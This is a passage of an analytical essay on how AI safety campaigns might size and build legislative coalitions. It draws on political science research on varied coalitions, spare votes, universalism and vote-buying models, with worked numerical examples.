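Lorenz's coefficients can be combined to estimate how a bill's chance of committee consideration varies with the partners it adds. Suppose a bill has a 25% chance and its supporters already outnumber its opponents. Ten more groups from industries already on its side would be associated with a fall to about 23%, while ten groups from ten new industries would be associated with a rise to about 29%. If opponents were ahead by at least ten groups, ten more supporters from industries already on its side would be associated with a rise to about 30%. When he later published the work as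 a journal article in 2020, Lorenz described the association with size as slight, so the small fall in the first case is not a reason to turn supporters away.

A single partner has a tiny effect. One group from a new industry would move the same bill from 25% to about 25.4%. If nothing changed at later stages, the decision rule would justify giving up only about 1.5% of the bill's value to add that group. This is an average, and a partner whom the committee chair trusts could be worth far more. But it is a reasonable starting point when a campaign knows only that a group represents a new industry.

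Lorenz thinks varied support helps because a committee chair takes it as a sign that a bill could survive later votes. His evidence is that variety was more strongly associated with consideration under divided government, when chairs have most reason to worry about those votes. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he applied the idea to two Republican bills from 2017. The bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act had opponents from a much wider range of interests than its supporters, and it failed. The tax bill had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters were more varied, and it passed. Republicans also agreed more about cutting taxes than about replacing a health insurance system, so the two cases do not isolate the effect of lobbying.

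Lorenz's results under single-party control are more relevant to the AI bills of 2025 and 2026, since Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House. He found no reliable advantage for varied coalitions in those conditions. But that estimate rests on only 789 bills from two Congresses, so he could easily have missed a modest advantage.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted, which is closer to a campaign's goal than a committee's attention is. Varied coalitions did significantly better on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying and worse on those that attracted little.

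Junk's explanation is based on signalling benefits, which come from showing policymakers broad support, and cooperation costs, which come from getting unlike groups to work together. When many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry more about a backlash, and coalition members have a stronger reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, the signalling benefits shrink but the cooperation costs remain. Many groups would probably fight over a major bill on frontier AI. A technical amendment about how companies report incidents might be easier to win with two expert partners than with twenty assorted ones.

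Later research also suggests that the kind of variety matters. Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) examined nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but showed no such preference for bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Dwidar then followed more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions working on social, racial and economic justice. She writes in *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that the successful coalitions had members with different backgrounds and specialties, and were organised in ways that helped them learn and adapt. A campaign could therefore choose partners who can do different jobs, such as a union that knows state legislators and a laboratory that can explain model testing.

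### Coalitions that form around likely winners

None of these studies assigned partners to bills at random, so broad coalitions may have formed around bills that were already popular. Suppose there are 50 easy bills, each with an 80% chance of passing, and 50 hard ones, each with a 20% chance, and that partners don't change those chances. If groups prefer to back bills that are likely to pass, 40 of the easy bills and only 10 of the hard ones might attract broad coalitions. On average, 68% of the bills with broad coalitions would then pass, compared with 32% of the rest.

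| | Easy bills | Hard bills | Expected to pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad coalition | 40 | 10 | 34 | 68% |
| Narrow coalition | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |

The broad coalitions appear to be more than twice as successful, even though they achieved nothing.

Mahoney and Baumgartner drew on interviews with over 300 advocates and a random sample of 98 federal issues from 1999 to 2002. The side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more contributions from political action committees won only 50%. Yet they also concluded that officials take up a cause when they see strong support and expect to win, so some of the 78% reflects officials' skill at choosing winners. *Policy Influence* suggests the opposite bias for mass campaigns, which may look ineffective because groups decide whether to launch them based on how likely they are to succeed.

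The bias can also hide a real benefit. In a 2017 book on varied coalitions, Robin Phinney found that they form more often when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. If campaigners look for unusual allies mainly when a bill is in trouble, the bills with the broadest support will include many of the hardest cases. Swapping the two rows of bills in the example would make broad coalitions appear to cut the pass rate by more than half.

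Lorenz tried to deal with both problems by controlling for the number of groups lobbying and how evenly they were divided. He also thought it unlikely that bills systematically attract new kinds of supporter once they start moving, because getting through committee does not make a bill relevant to more industries. That is plausible for a bill about horse shows but less convincing for AI, where groups from many industries have reason to be on good terms with the sponsors of a bill that looks likely to pass.

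Sponsors often change a bill to win supporters, and counting supporters cannot separate the effect of a new partner from the effect of text that is easier to support. This problem matters more than the previous one for deciding what to concede. Lorenz's measure also doesn't show whether the bill that reached committee was still worth passing. His figures concern p, so a campaign has to work out V′ for itself.

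The Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters, for example, dates from after the State Senate's unanimous vote. Some of those groups may have helped produce the vote and others may have joined a bill that was already doing well, but the list doesn't show which.

### Broad alliances and shared slogans

Some people worried about AI fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, while others concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions for data labelers. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that the feud between these two camps was helping industry lobbyists. They proposed that the camps work together on policies that each could support for its own reasons.

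Their list included more technical staff for government, better ways to measure AI risks, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers and clear rules on liability. Under the decision rule, adding a second camp in support of these policies raises p without lowering V. An auditor with access to a company's records could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, so neither camp would have to give up its own test to get the other's.

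This is a good argument for cooperation on those policies, and audits and incident reports later appeared in several of the main AI bills. But a list of things everyone already wants leaves out the hardest choices. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that their list was not a complete programme for governing AI. It did not include a government power to stop a dangerous model. A campaign that assigns most of V to that power would still have to persuade its new allies to support it, or offer them something in return.

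Critics of broad alliances worry about partners who share only a slogan. In comments at Transformer, a publication about AI, one reader warned that a safety movement tied too closely to left-wing causes could not influence a Republican administration. Another objected to treating unemployment as a safety problem at all. These are individual opinions, but they describe two real drawbacks. The first is a fall in p among lawmakers who dislike the new partner, and the second is added scope.

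The reader who feared polarisation wanted to broaden the movement, not shrink it, by also appealing to the populist right with arguments about work and extinction that conservatives would find persuasive. That position fits the evidence on varied coalitions better than a simple preference for broad or narrow ones does.

A shared slogan causes the most trouble when lawmakers start drafting. Illustrators, a drivers' union and a group worried about biological weapons could all campaign to "slow down AI". A limit on the largest training runs might please the group worried about biological weapons but do nothing for the illustrators, who object that companies trained image generators on their work. Opponents could then offer only a rule requiring payment for that work, which might satisfy the illustrators without changing the risk of biological weapons. The illustrators would have good reason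 to accept it and leave the coalition.

A campaign can look for this weakness before it makes any concessions by showing each prospective partner the bill's text and asking which sections it would lobby for, which it could do without, and what rival offer would satisfy it. If the illustrators would lobby for a limit on training runs in return for a payment rule in the same bill, the campaign can judge whether that trade is worth making. If they would only endorse the slogan, the campaign can leave the bill unchanged and ask them to sign an open statement instead.

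## Spare votes as insurance against uncertainty and defection

A campaign with exactly enough pledges loses if one supporter falls ill, has second thoughts or gives in to a party leader. Riker's theorem assumes perfect information, but his looser version of the size principle allows for this risk. He wrote that people who are unsure how much a new participant adds "may be expected to aim at more than a minimum winning coalition" (quoted in Williams, 2013, *Governing Coalition Agreements and Legislative Vote Outcomes in the 55th British Parliament*), but he did not say how much more.

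### The chance that enough pledges hold

Suppose a bill needs 41 votes, a majority in California's 80-seat State Assembly. Each pledged supporter votes for it with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and nobody else votes for it. With 41 pledges, the bill passes only if all 41 supporters keep their pledges, which has a probability of 0.9^41, or about 1.3%.

With 42 pledges, the bill passes if all of them hold (1.2%) or if exactly one fails (42 × 0.1 × 0.9^41, or 5.6%), for a total of 6.8%. For n pledges, the chance is the sum, over every k from 41 to n, of

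C(n, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k)

where k is the number of supporters who keep their word and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Pledges | Chance of passing | Added by the last pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.3% | |
| 43 | 18.2% | 11.5 points |
| 45 | 52.7% | 18.1 points |
| 47 | 81.4% | 12.5 points |
| 49 | 94.8% | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 97.5% | 2.7 points |
| 51 | 98.9% | 1.4 points |
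| 55 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1 points |

The 45th pledge adds the most, and each one after that adds less. A new pledge changes the result only if exactly 40 of the others hold, which is quite likely when there are 44 others and very unlikely when there are 54.

The previous section's rule, which multiplies a bill's value by its chance of passing, can turn these figures into a target number of pledges. Suppose the original bill is worth 100 and each pledge beyond the 41st requires concessions that lower that value by a fixed amount.

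| Cost of each extra pledge | Best number of pledges | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 89 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 46 | 34 |

A tenfold increase in the concessions needed for each spare vote lowers the best number of spare votes by only five. Even a campaign that has to make painful concessions should therefore want a few spare votes, unless it would do better to wait for the next session. When each vote requires the largest concessions, the campaign would give up half the bill and still lose almost a third of the time.

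These targets depend heavily on how reliable the pledges are. With 50 pledges, the bill's chance of passing falls from 97.5% to 79% if each pledge holds with probability 0.85, and to 44% if that probability is 0.8. Few campaigns could tell these three levels of reliability apart in advance.

Checking existing pledges can be as useful as collecting new ones. If a campaign with 46 pledges raised their reliability from 0.9 to 0.95, the bill's chance of passing would rise from 69% to 97%, about the same as adding four more pledges at the old reliability. Without changing the bill, the campaign could ask supporters to commit publicly, or find out which amendments would make them change their minds.

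### When many supporters leave at once

Supporters rarely decide independently. A party leader may ask twenty members to oppose a bill, or an industry campaign may frighten every member facing a close election. Spare votes give much less protection against these group defections than against independent ones.

Suppose a party leader has a one-in-five chance of publicly opposing the bill. Each pledge holds with probability 0.7 if the leader opposes it and 0.95 if not. The average is still 0.9 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7), so each supporter is as reliable as before.

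| Pledges | Independent pledges | If the leader opposes the bill | With a one-in-five chance of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.3% | Under 0.1% | 9.8% |
| 45 | 52.7% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 4.0% | 80.8% |
| 55 | Over 99.9% | 28.3% | 85.7% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 66.9% | 93.4% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 87.8% | 97.6% |

With 50 pledges, the bill now fails about one time in five instead of one in forty. Nine spare votes are enough to cover ordinary absences, but the bill loses 15 votes on average if the leader opposes it. The campaign would need 64 pledges to bring the risk of failure back down to one in forty.

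A coalition with few spare votes is more likely to pass its bill when defections are correlated than when they are independent. With 45 pledges, the chance of passing rises from 53% to 74%, because most defections happen together and the bill is fairly safe the rest of the time. Shared risks therefore mainly hurt campaigns that thought they had enough spare votes.

Recruiting supporters who answer to different people also protects the coalition. Suppose the 50 supporters belong to several groups of equal size, each with its own leader, and each leader has an independent one-in-five chance of turning against the bill.

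| How the 50 supporters are divided | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One group of 50 | 80.8% |
| Two groups of 25 | 84.2% |
| Five groups of 10 | 91.8% |
| 50 individuals | 97.5% |

Spreading the supporters across five groups helps about as much as adding nine members to the single group. A campaign with 50 pledges from one party's moderates might therefore concede more to win ten votes elsewhere than to win ten more moderates, even though both would add ten votes.

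Party labels are only a rough guide to which supporters would defect independently. A Republican and a Democrat who depend on the same large employer may leave together, while two Democrats may stay for unrelated reasons, one because of a union and the other because of parents worried about chatbots. A campaign can ask each supporter whose opposition would change their vote. If the same name keeps coming up, the coalition is less varied than it looks. Variety would help much less against events that could affect every group at once, such as a president's veto threat.

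### Votes held in reserve

Legislative leaders can insure a bill more easily by having members promise to vote for it only if their votes are needed. Tip O'Neill, later Speaker of the House, described such a promise from the 1950s in his memoirs. Leo O'Brien, who represented Albany, had promised Speaker Sam Rayburn his vote on an offshore oil bill and then wanted to withdraw. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and watch the doorkeeper, who would signal if he was free to vote as his district wished. O'Brien found thirteen other members there waiting for the same signal.

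In 1993, Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, privately promised to support President Clinton's budget if her vote proved necessary. It did, and the budget passed the House by 218 to 216. She lost her seat the next year.

A member may ask for less in return for a promise to vote yes only if needed, since the leader will probably never use it. But these promises only help when the count is close. If a bill is clearly going to lose, these members have no reason to anger their voters by supporting it, so a narrow loss can become a large one. In August 1994, the House voted down the terms of debate for Clinton's crime bill by 15 votes, after several members who had been willing to help if needed saw that it would fail and voted no.

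Votes held in reserve also make the final vote a misleading measure of coalition size. If Rayburn had won by one vote with fourteen members in reserve, the result would have looked like a minimum winning coalition, even though he was heavily insured. Some of the narrow House majorities since the mid-1990s may have had similar reserves.

An AI safety group cannot reward lawmakers the way a Speaker can, but it can ask undecided ones whether they would vote for the bill if it were one vote short. A lawmaker who expects an expensive fight at the next election might agree to that but refuse an open pledge.

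### Giving something to everyone

Spare votes can protect a bill, but legislators may also want insurance for themselves. Barry Weingast used this motive to explain why Congress often passes spending bills with something for nearly every district, a practice political scientists call universalism. *The geographic scope of domestic spending* (1995) traces the term to David Mayhew, who in 1974 connected the practice with legislators' desire for re-election.

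Weingast's *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979) models a legislature with n districts. Each member proposes a local project that is worth b to their district and costs c, which all the districts split equally. No other member would vote for a single project on its own, so members combine their projects into one bill.

If a coalition of m members passes a bill with only its own projects, every district pays mc/n, including those that get nothing. If all coalitions of that size are equally likely, a member has an m/n chance of being included. The expected gain is

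(m/n)b − (m/n)c = (m/n)(b − c)

A bill that includes every district's project gives each district b − c for certain. As long as the projects are worth more than they cost, this is more than a district can expect on average from a bill that includes only a bare majority's projects.

Suppose there are 80 districts, and each project is worth $10 million and costs $6 million. If a coalition of 41 funds only its own projects, each member's district gains about $6.9 million and each of the other 39 districts loses about $3.1 million. A member who does not know which side she will be on can expect to gain $2.05 million on average, compared with $4 million if every project goes ahead.

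Once she knows she is among the 41, she prefers to leave out the other 39, because that would raise her gain from $4 million to $6.9 million. Weingast's argument therefore depends on members agreeing to include everyone before they know who would win, and then keeping the agreement. Weingast and Kenneth Shepsle developed the argument further in 1981, again giving uncertainty about being left out as the main reason for universalism.

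Committee experiments before 1982 mostly supported the prediction that minimum winning coalitions would form. *Universalism in Experimental Committees* (1982) reports that the result changed when participants could also choose an option that benefited everyone and had a high enough expected payoff. People may therefore form narrow coalitions partly because nobody has offered them a good broad alternative.

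Universal coalitions can also be wasteful. If each project cost $11 million and was still worth $10 million, the bill with all 80 projects would cost every district $1 million more than it gained. A minimal coalition would pass only 41 projects, so the total loss across all districts would be about half as large.

Most of an AI safety law's benefit does not go to particular districts, so Weingast's model fits only some of what a bill might contain, such as funding for AI testing centres around the country. It might also describe campaigners who agree early on to keep one another's favourite sections because none of them knows whose would otherwise be cut. This is a good deal if each section is worth more to its supporters than the votes it loses are worth to the others. Once the sections start driving away votes, the deal has the same flaw as 80 overpriced projects.

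### Partners who leave after getting what they want

Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, started from the conflict in Weingast's argument, in which legislators want to include everyone beforehand but as few as possible afterwards. They modeled vote trading in a legislature that also chooses its own voting rule. Legislatures in the model almost never choose rules that guarantee either bare majorities or universal coalitions. Coalitions of any size in between can form, but they are "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to keep their members cooperating.

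A simplified example shows why a coalition might need an extra member. Five legislators each have a bill that brings its sponsor a benefit of 8 and a loss of 1 for each of the five, including the sponsor. The bills come to a vote one at a time, and each needs three votes. A, B and C agree to support one another's bills. If they all keep the agreement, their three bills pass and each of them gains 8 − 3 = 5.

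A's bill passes first. A has now gained 7 and will lose 1 for each further bill that passes, so she would do better to vote against the other two, which would then fail. B and C can foresee this, so they have good reason not to support A's bill.

Now suppose D joins. If A leaves after her bill passes, B, C and D still have three votes and can pass the rest. A loses from their bills whether she stays or not, so she no longer gains by leaving. Each member of the larger coalition ends up with 4 instead of 5, but the agreement can survive one departure.

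The four-member coalition could not survive two defections. If A and B both left after their own bills had passed, C and D could not pass theirs. Adding E would solve that problem but reduce everyone's gain to 3. The right size therefore depends on how many partners might leave together, as it did when supporters shared a leader. In a legislature whose members trust one another, or expect to need each other's votes next year, three members might be enough.

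In a parliamentary government, the partners trade support over several years. In Williams's summary of the theory, parties build oversized coalitions so that the government can survive a vote of no confidence if a partner defects after getting its share.

A single AI bill gives partners fewer chances to win a concession and then defect, because all of its sections become law together. But a trade association could persuade a committee to narrow a definition and still have its allies oppose the bill on the floor. If the campaign has enough votes without those allies, it can credibly threaten to restore the old wording. Without spare votes, it may have to make another concession. The risk of defection is greater when a deal covers two bills and one partner's bill passes first.

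### Evidence from parliamentary governments

In *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, Volden and Carrubba (2004) tested their theory against four others using data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. Few earlier studies had tested all five together.

| Oversized governments form when or because | Result |
|---|---|
| Coalition bargains are harder to maintain (Carrubba and Volden) | Best supported |
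| The largest party is small and far from the centre (Crombez) | Mixed support |
| Existing policy is extreme (Baron and Diermeier) | Not supported |
| The government wants a majority in the upper house (Lijphart; Sjölin) | Not supported |
| Partners want allies next to one another on the political spectrum (Axelrod) | Such coalitions form, but apparently for other reasons |

The evidence favours the idea that spare members protect a bargain, but it comes from two researchers testing their own theory. It shows which circumstances are associated with oversized governments and doesn't establish what party leaders were thinking.

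The mixed result for Crombez's model is harder to interpret. *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (Crombez, 1994) had found support for the model in eleven democracies. The model predicts that as the largest party becomes bigger and more central, oversized coalitions give way to minimal ones, and then to minority governments. If something similar happens with individual bills, a sponsor far from the political centre might need a broader coalition than a moderate would.

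Many lawmakers in both parties dislike the lack of federal AI rules. They might all prefer a modest safety law to nothing, which would make a large coalition easy to assemble. The 2004 test's negative result about existing policy is only weak evidence against this happening in Congress, because the test looked at governments, and joining a government is a much bigger commitment than voting for one bill.

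Later research has not settled why oversized governments form so often. In *Supersize me*, Tuttnauer singles out Finland, Switzerland and Israel as countries with many of them. Improta suggests that parties may have lacked complete information when they bargained. Seat counts are public before negotiations begin, so if uncertainty was the reason, it was probably about whether partners, or a party's own members, would stay loyal.

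More than one explanation for oversized coalitions may be right. In *Re-evaluating the Theoretical Progress of Oversized Coalition Models*, Niikawa and Corcaci note that statistical tests have confirmed the existing models. They instead use qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. This method suits the problem, since one government might add a party because it distrusts a partner, and another because it needs two-thirds of the votes to change the constitution.

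### Telling the explanations apart in an AI bill

A 60 to 20 vote in the California Assembly would be compatible with all of these explanations, and with no bargaining at all. Working out which was right would require records from before the vote, especially whip counts, the private tallies that leaders and campaigners keep of how members intend to vote.

If the sponsors wanted insurance against miscounts, they would concede a lot when they had 43 pledges, less at 50 and almost nothing at 60, unless they feared that many supporters would leave together. Under universalism, they would offer something to nearly everyone early, including members who had already promised their votes. If they feared that a partner would take its concession and leave, they would look for extra votes around the time that partner got what it wanted.

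The timing of late switches also helps explain them. Members held in reserve would wait until the bill had 41 votes and then vote no. Partners who had already collected their reward might vote no sooner, while they could still defeat the bill. If undecided members voted yes after the 41st vote, they were probably joining a winner, and the sponsors may not have needed to offer them anything.

Abstentions are harder to interpret, partly because their effect depends on the legislature. The California Assembly requires 41 votes in favour however many members take part, so abstaining hurts a bill as much as voting no. In the US House, an ordinary bill needs a majority of those voting, and an abstention makes that majority slightly easier to reach. A California member who abstains on an AI bill may be a reserve supporter released because their vote wasn't needed, a supporter who has given in to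 pressure, or someone who never liked the bill. A whip count from the day before could distinguish the supporters from the member who never liked the bill, and the order in which members voted could help tell the two kinds of supporter apart.

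## Why a large majority can be cheaper when opponents bid last

A bill's sponsors may lose some supporters by chance, through illness or a change of mind, but opponents deliberately target the supporters who would be easiest to win over, often after the sponsors have made their promises. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a bare majority is usually not the cheapest coalition to build against such opponents.

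*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) models a lobbyist who faces no rival. The lobbyist buys just enough votes to pass a bill, paying the most to legislators who slightly oppose it and nothing to supporters, who will vote for it anyway. But with no votes to spare, a rival could defeat the bill by winning over any one of these legislators, including a supporter the lobbyist didn't pay.

### Making every route to defeat too expensive

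In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a bill's sponsors first offer lawmakers rewards for voting yes. Opponents see all the offers and respond with their own. Each lawmaker then takes the better offer, after allowing for how much they like or dislike the bill. The model measures rewards in money, but paying a lawmaker for a vote is a crime, so real rewards are less direct, such as a local project, a share of the credit or support at the next election.

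Suppose a legislature has nine members, a bill needs five votes, and opponents can spend up to 20. No member cares about the bill either way, and a member with two equal offers sides with the sponsors. If the sponsors reward only five members, opponents need to win over just one, so the sponsors must offer each of the five 20, for a total of 100.

With six members, opponents must win over two. The sponsors can cut each offer to 10, which lowers the total to 60, because winning over any two members would still cost opponents 20. For a coalition of k members, opponents must win over k − 4 of them, so each member gets 20/(k − 4) and the total is 20k/(k − 4).

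| Members rewarded | Members opponents must win over | Offer to each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 36 |

The offers have to be equal here because opponents will go after the cheapest members. If the sponsors divided the same 60 among six members as 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5, opponents could win over the last two for slightly more than 10 in total. The extra money for the first two would be wasted.

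The sponsors' cheapest plan is to reward all nine members, at a cost of 36. Opponents then spend nothing, because they can't afford to win over any five. If the bill is worth less than 36 to the sponsors, they make no offers, because any cheaper plan would fail.

Moving last is therefore a large advantage. The sponsors must be willing to spend 1.8 times as much as the opponents, even though no legislator dislikes the bill. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008) call this ratio the hurdle factor and study it for many kinds of voting rule in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*. In a House of Representatives with 435 indifferent members, the hurdle factor would be just under two. A bare majority of 218 would cost the sponsors 218 times the opponents' budget, because each member would need an offer equal to that whole budget.

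### When the next member costs too much

Rewarding everyone is cheapest only because no member minds voting for the bill. Suppose instead that the first five members are indifferent, but the sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth need an extra 6, 12, 18 and 24, respectively, to offset their dislike of it.

| Member added | Cost of that member | Saved on the others | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 16 | 50 | 66 |
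| Seventh | 18.7 | 20 | 64.7 |
| Eighth | 23 | 11.7 | 76 |
| Ninth | 28 | 8 | 96 |

The sixth member costs 16, which is the standard offer of 10 plus 6 to make up for disliking the bill, but lets the sponsors cut the other five offers from 20 to 10, saving 50. The seventh member saves slightly more than they cost, and the eighth costs about twice what they save, so seven is the cheapest size. Adding members lowers the total cost until the next member's price exceeds the saving on everyone else.

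Sponsors who stopped at six would pay 1.3 more than the minimum, while those who stopped at five would pay 35.3 more. The first spare vote saves far more than the second, so a campaign that cannot estimate these prices accurately has more to lose from having no spare votes than from having one too few.

The cheapest size also depends on how much opponents can spend. With the same nine members, it changes as follows:

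| Opponents' budget | Cheapest coalition | Cost of that coalition | Cost of a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 36 | 50 |
| 20 | 7 | 64.7 | 100 |
| 60 | 8 | 156 | 300 |
| 150 | 9 | 330 | 750 |

Five members are enough if opponents have less than 3 to spend. The best size rises to six members when they have 3, seven at 18, eight at 54 and nine at 120. Each step takes a much larger increase in their budget than the one before, partly because the remaining members dislike the bill more and partly because each new member reduces the other offers by less.

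Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, derive a formula that applies when all the members dislike the bill equally. Let n be the number of members (an odd number), W the opponents' budget and d the amount that would offset one member's dislike. The sponsors should build a coalition from which opponents would have to win over about

√((n − 1)W / 2d)

members, up to the limit set by the size of the legislature. If the opponents' budget quadruples, this number doubles. If the members' dislike quadruples, it halves.

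For California's 80-seat Assembly, where a bill needs 41 votes, the same reasoning gives √(40W/d) as the number of members opponents should have to win over to block the bill. If opponents can spend ten times what it takes to offset one member's dislike of the bill, that number is 20, so the coalition should have 60 members. It would cost about a fifth as much as a coalition of 41. It is also larger than the 50 or so pledges that were enough to protect a bill against independent defections. But Assembly members don't all dislike a bill equally, and the last few of those 60 votes would probably cost much more than the formula assumes.

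### Which unnecessary partners are worth paying

Under Riker's argument, a coalition gives nothing to a partner whose votes it does not need. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, it may give something to only some of these partners. In the earlier example of four parties with 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats, suppose that the parties are indifferent to a bill and opponents can spend 20.

If the sponsors reward only the 26-seat and 25-seat parties, opponents can defeat the bill by winning over either one. The sponsors must therefore give each party 20, for a total of 40. If they also reward the 40-seat party, whose votes they do not need to pass the bill, opponents must win over two of the three. The sponsors can then offer each party 10, for a total of 30.

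Paying the nine-seat party would not let them lower their other offers, because opponents would still have to win over only one member of the original pair, or two of the three larger parties. The 40-seat party is worth paying because opponents must then win over more parties.

A campaign can apply the same test to an offer of support. If a trade association offers to bring ten lawmakers to a bill that already has a majority, the campaign should ask whether opponents would then have to persuade ten more people. If all ten would follow the association's lead, opponents might only have to persuade the association.

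### A mistake about bare majorities

Groseclose and Snyder simplified the mathematics by deriving their main results for a continuous legislature, in which each member is a vanishingly small share of the whole. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, reworked the model for a finite number of members, as in real legislatures, and worked out when the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and when it is the whole legislature. He also showed that Groseclose and Snyder were wrong about when a bare majority could be cheapest.

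They accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000). They wrote that their result holds if the coalition is "nonflooded", meaning that the winning side does not reward every member. In a "flooded" coalition, every member gets a reward. They also argued that another of Banks's results supported their broader claim that bare majorities should be rare.

In a seven-member example from Fehrler and Schneider, a bill needs four votes to pass. Three members like the bill, and opponents would have to pay each of them 12.5 to change sides. The other four dislike it and would each need 19.5 just to become indifferent.

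If opponents can spend only 12, they can't win over any of the three supporters, so the sponsors can leave those three unrewarded and add a single opponent of the bill for 31.5. This bare majority is the cheapest option. Adding two would cost 51 and save nothing on the three supporters, whom the sponsors already pay nothing.

If opponents can spend 60, even the three supporters need rewards.

| Coalition size | Total cost if opponents can spend 60 |
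|---|---|
| 4 | 222 |
| 5 | 151.5 |
| 6 | 141 |
| 7 | 145.5 |

The best coalition now has six members, and the three who already liked the bill get 7.5 each. Rewarding lawmakers who supported a bill from the start can therefore be worthwhile against a rich opponent, though it would be a waste against a poor one. For an AI safety campaign, this means checking whether committed supporters could withstand an expensive opposing campaign before spending everything on undecided members.

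Le Breton and Zaporozhets point out that Banks assumed a majority of legislators initially preferred existing law, and that he did not work out the best coalition size for every case between a bare majority and the whole legislature. Dippel (2012) later proved in *Groseclose and Snyder in finite legislatures* that the original model's main propositions hold for finite legislatures in general. The remaining doubts are about whether real lobbying resembles the model.

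### Do opponents really move last?

Groseclose and Snyder gave two reasons to think opponents bid last. Sponsors have to propose a change before anyone can defend existing law against it. A coalition that must hold together over several sessions also gives opponents repeated chances to attack. In 2001, the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman called the fixed order artificial, asking what would stop an opposing group from approaching legislators at the same time as the sponsors.

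Each description fits some stages of an AI bill. Once the sponsors publish an amendment, opponents can see which lawmakers it was meant to satisfy and try to win them back before the vote. But technology companies also lobby during drafting, when the sponsors can usually still respond to what the companies offer.

The predicted cost depends heavily on the order of moves. Fehrler and Schneider worked out a case with three nearly indifferent legislators, in which changing the law is worth 25 to the sponsors and keeping it is worth 2 to the opponents. If the opponents move last, the sponsors build an oversized coalition by rewarding all three legislators, and spend 5. If both sides move at once, the sponsors reward all three only a quarter of the time, offer 2.25 on average and accept a 1% to 4% risk of losing.

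The advantage of moving last also disappears if the bidding can continue indefinitely. Le Breton and Zaporozhets describe a model by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky in which the two sides keep raising their offers. If their budgets are limited and the legislators are indifferent, the side with more money wins, even if it has only slightly more, so the sponsors no longer need nearly twice as much as their opponents.

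Fehrler and Schneider tested the original model on students in Zurich, in what they believed was the first experiment of its kind. In one set of sessions, 82 students took turns as sponsors and opponents. The sponsors made offers to seven computerised legislators, and the opponents saw those offers before making their own. In four of the scenarios, all seven legislators had the same view of the bill, and the sponsors should always have won.

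| Value of winning to opponents | Each legislator's dislike | Predicted coalition | Average coalition when sponsors won | How often sponsors won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |

The students often built oversized coalitions and mostly changed the size in the direction the model predicts. But their coalitions were too large when a bare majority was best and too small when they should have rewarded everyone. The first mistake cost little, since by the formula a fifth member would have raised the total only from 126 to 127.5. In the most expensive of the four scenarios, about a third of the sponsors offered nothing, although they could have won at a profit.

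Most sponsors made equal offers when the legislators were identical, but only about a third made the offers equally hard to beat when the legislators' views differed. Many probably divided the money equally because it was easy, without seeing why it worked.

Another 80 students played the same scenarios with both sides making offers at once. When opponents valued winning at 60, winning coalitions were smaller on average than when opponents bid last, with 5.5 members instead of 6.6 if the legislators were nearly indifferent and 4.9 instead of 6.2 if they disliked the bill. Across the scenarios with identical legislators, including one that sponsors could not profitably win, the model explained 42% of the variation in the number of rewards when opponents moved last and only 10% when they did not. These results suggest that a campaign should seek a larger margin when opponents will have time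 to respond to its final offers, and a smaller one when the vote will follow quickly. But the legislators were computer programs that always took the better offer, so the experiment tested how people choose bids, not how politicians respond to them.

### Uncertain votes and unknown budgets

The model assumes that both sides know exactly how each legislator will respond to an offer, so the side that will lose foresees its defeat and spends nothing. In practice, groups on both sides usually campaign on a major bill, as they did on SB 53.

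Like Hummel (2009) before them, Buzard and Saiegh (2016) put the model in a random setting. Their paper, *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty*, studies three legislators whose views are partly unknown. An offer makes a yes vote more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides may spend money on the same bill because neither can be sure of losing. Each side rewards more legislators the more it values the policy, and it often leaves its closest ally unrewarded.

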